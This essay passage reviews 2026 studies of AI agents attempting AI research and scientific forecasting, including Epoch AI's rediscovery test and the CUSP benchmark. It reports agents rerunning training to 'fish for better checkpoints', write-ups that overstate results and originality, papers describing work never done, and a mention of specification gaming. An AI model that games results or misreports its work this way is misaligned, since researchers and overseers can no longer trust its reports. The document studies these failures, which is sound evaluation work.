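Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. That method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), changes the feedback an LLM learns from when it practises a task such as programming. Usually the LLM receives only a score for each attempt, but this method also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The model reviews its attempt alongside the feedback, and is then trained to make the changes it would make with the feedback even when it doesn't have it.

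Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen this paper, for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But Sol's method slowed training, and at equal running times the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which they count as no improvement.

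Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training). Both models' write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were.

The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so knowing the idea was not enough to make it work.

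The test covers a single, successful method. Most human teams trying to invent a training method with the same resources would probably fall short of it too. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no fixed score to raise. It used the main questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as if for a leading conference,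 and gave them a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. They left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

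Before the runs, 12 of the researchers' collaborators predicted the results, giving a median 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Like Hilbert, they misjudged which part would be hard. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get hopelessly stuck on them, which didn't happen.

Two questions is a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written the papers. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a larger test with similar results. Scientists at US national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

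### Asking AI whether and when

A forecaster could also ask an AI system when the breakthrough will come. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this kind of prediction with CUSP, a benchmark that covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They compared six models on advances that came after each model's training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best at identifying methods:

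| Question about an advance | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four methods will make it possible? | 79.2% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Will it happen by a given date? | 49.1% correct | 57% by always answering no |
| How could somebody achieve it? | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real method |
| In which month will it appear? | 9.5 months too late on average | Half the errors were above 6.5 months |

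GPT-5.4 appears to be better at predicting what a discovery will be than whether it will happen, the reverse of what Popper's argument would suggest. Much of this difference comes from the multiple-choice format, which shows the right method beside three wrong ones, so the model only has to recognise it. When GPT-5.4 had to propose a method itself, its proposals were usually plausible but not much like what the scientists did.

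The yes-or-no questions are also quite specific. One asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing. Researchers did show this, but GPT-5.4 answered no. It also wrongly answered yes to an altered version in which the drugs left pain relief unchanged. To get both right, a forecaster has to know how the experiment will turn out. The scores are therefore weak evidence about a notional forecast, such as that somebody will find some safer painkiller.

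All six models also gave dates that were too late on average. Part of this error may come from the benchmark, which includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a good forecaster's dates will look too late on average if the benchmark leaves out every advance that took longer.

Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while one of the models, GPT-4o, answered 52.5% correctly. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, and some participants may have half remembered the answers, even though they were told to skip advances they recognised.

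An AI system that is bad at forecasting discoveries might still make them. For example, it could rate an attempt to prove a theorem almost hopeless and then help find the proof.

### Checkable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and on open-ended ones. In mathematics, people can use Lean to check whether a proof is right. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, says that in open-ended research it is often unclear whether an approach is working, and researchers may have to backtrack or try something unconventional.

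Reliable checking makes failure cheap. OpenAI's model could fail to solve 94% of its problems and still produce a historic set of results. Now suppose that 6% of an AI system's ideas for AI research would work, and that a quick experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. The share of passed ideas that are good is:

0.06 × 0.9 / (0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.2) ≈ 22%

Researchers would then spend most of their larger, more expensive experiments on bad ideas.

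AI already does well on parts of AI research that have a clear score. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* describes a study in which agents improved a model's results on all ten tests of unwanted behaviour, and their best method beat experienced researchers' proposals. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train a small image-recognition program quickly. Fable 5 introduced new ideas, while earlier models mostly adjusted settings. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search raised a score from 48.0% to 69.4% in ten rounds, but the models' ideas tended to stop improving early.

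Having a score can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's task had one too. The quality of the check also matters. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but a useless training method can beat a good one by luck, as repeated runs by Sol and Fable 5 showed. Testing a training method also takes hours on expensive chips, so a system can try far fewer ideas that fail.

The evidence for the gap is good, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker, because Kirgis and colleagues measured open-ended research at only one point in time. Performance on practical research tasks is rising. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. But people usually chose those tasks, and Help Net Security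 reports that OpenAI's agents still did little high-level planning. The newest models also still struggle with less tidy work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The gap may be widening only because AI has improved very quickly at mathematics and more slowly at open-ended work.

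Slow progress on the open-ended part of research could limit the whole search. Suppose a breakthrough takes six years on average, with three spent on engineering and experiments and three on choosing questions and judging results. If AI made both parts 100 times faster, breakthroughs would arrive about every 22 days. If it sped up only the first part, they would arrive about every three years. In that second case, the chance of at least three breakthroughs in six years would rise from 8% to about 32%, a large improvement but still far from certain.

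### What would show that the success carries over?

Repeating Epoch AI's test with more methods would be a good start. Researchers could choose ten recent training methods in advance and give AI systems that have never seen them the same resources as human teams. Matching one method would show that an AI system can do this kind of research. If a system matched seven, Laplace's rule would put its chance of matching the next comparable method at 67%, which forecasters could use as a base rate for research done by AI systems.

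Rediscovery would still show only that AI can find what people have already found. Nobody has yet found the missing breakthrough for AGI, so the most convincing result would be a new method that closes one of the gaps Hassabis lists. To close the gap in continual learning, an AI system would have to invent a way for a model to learn an unfamiliar job over several months without losing its earlier skills. Other laboratories would have to reproduce the result on large models, using a test they had set before the search began.
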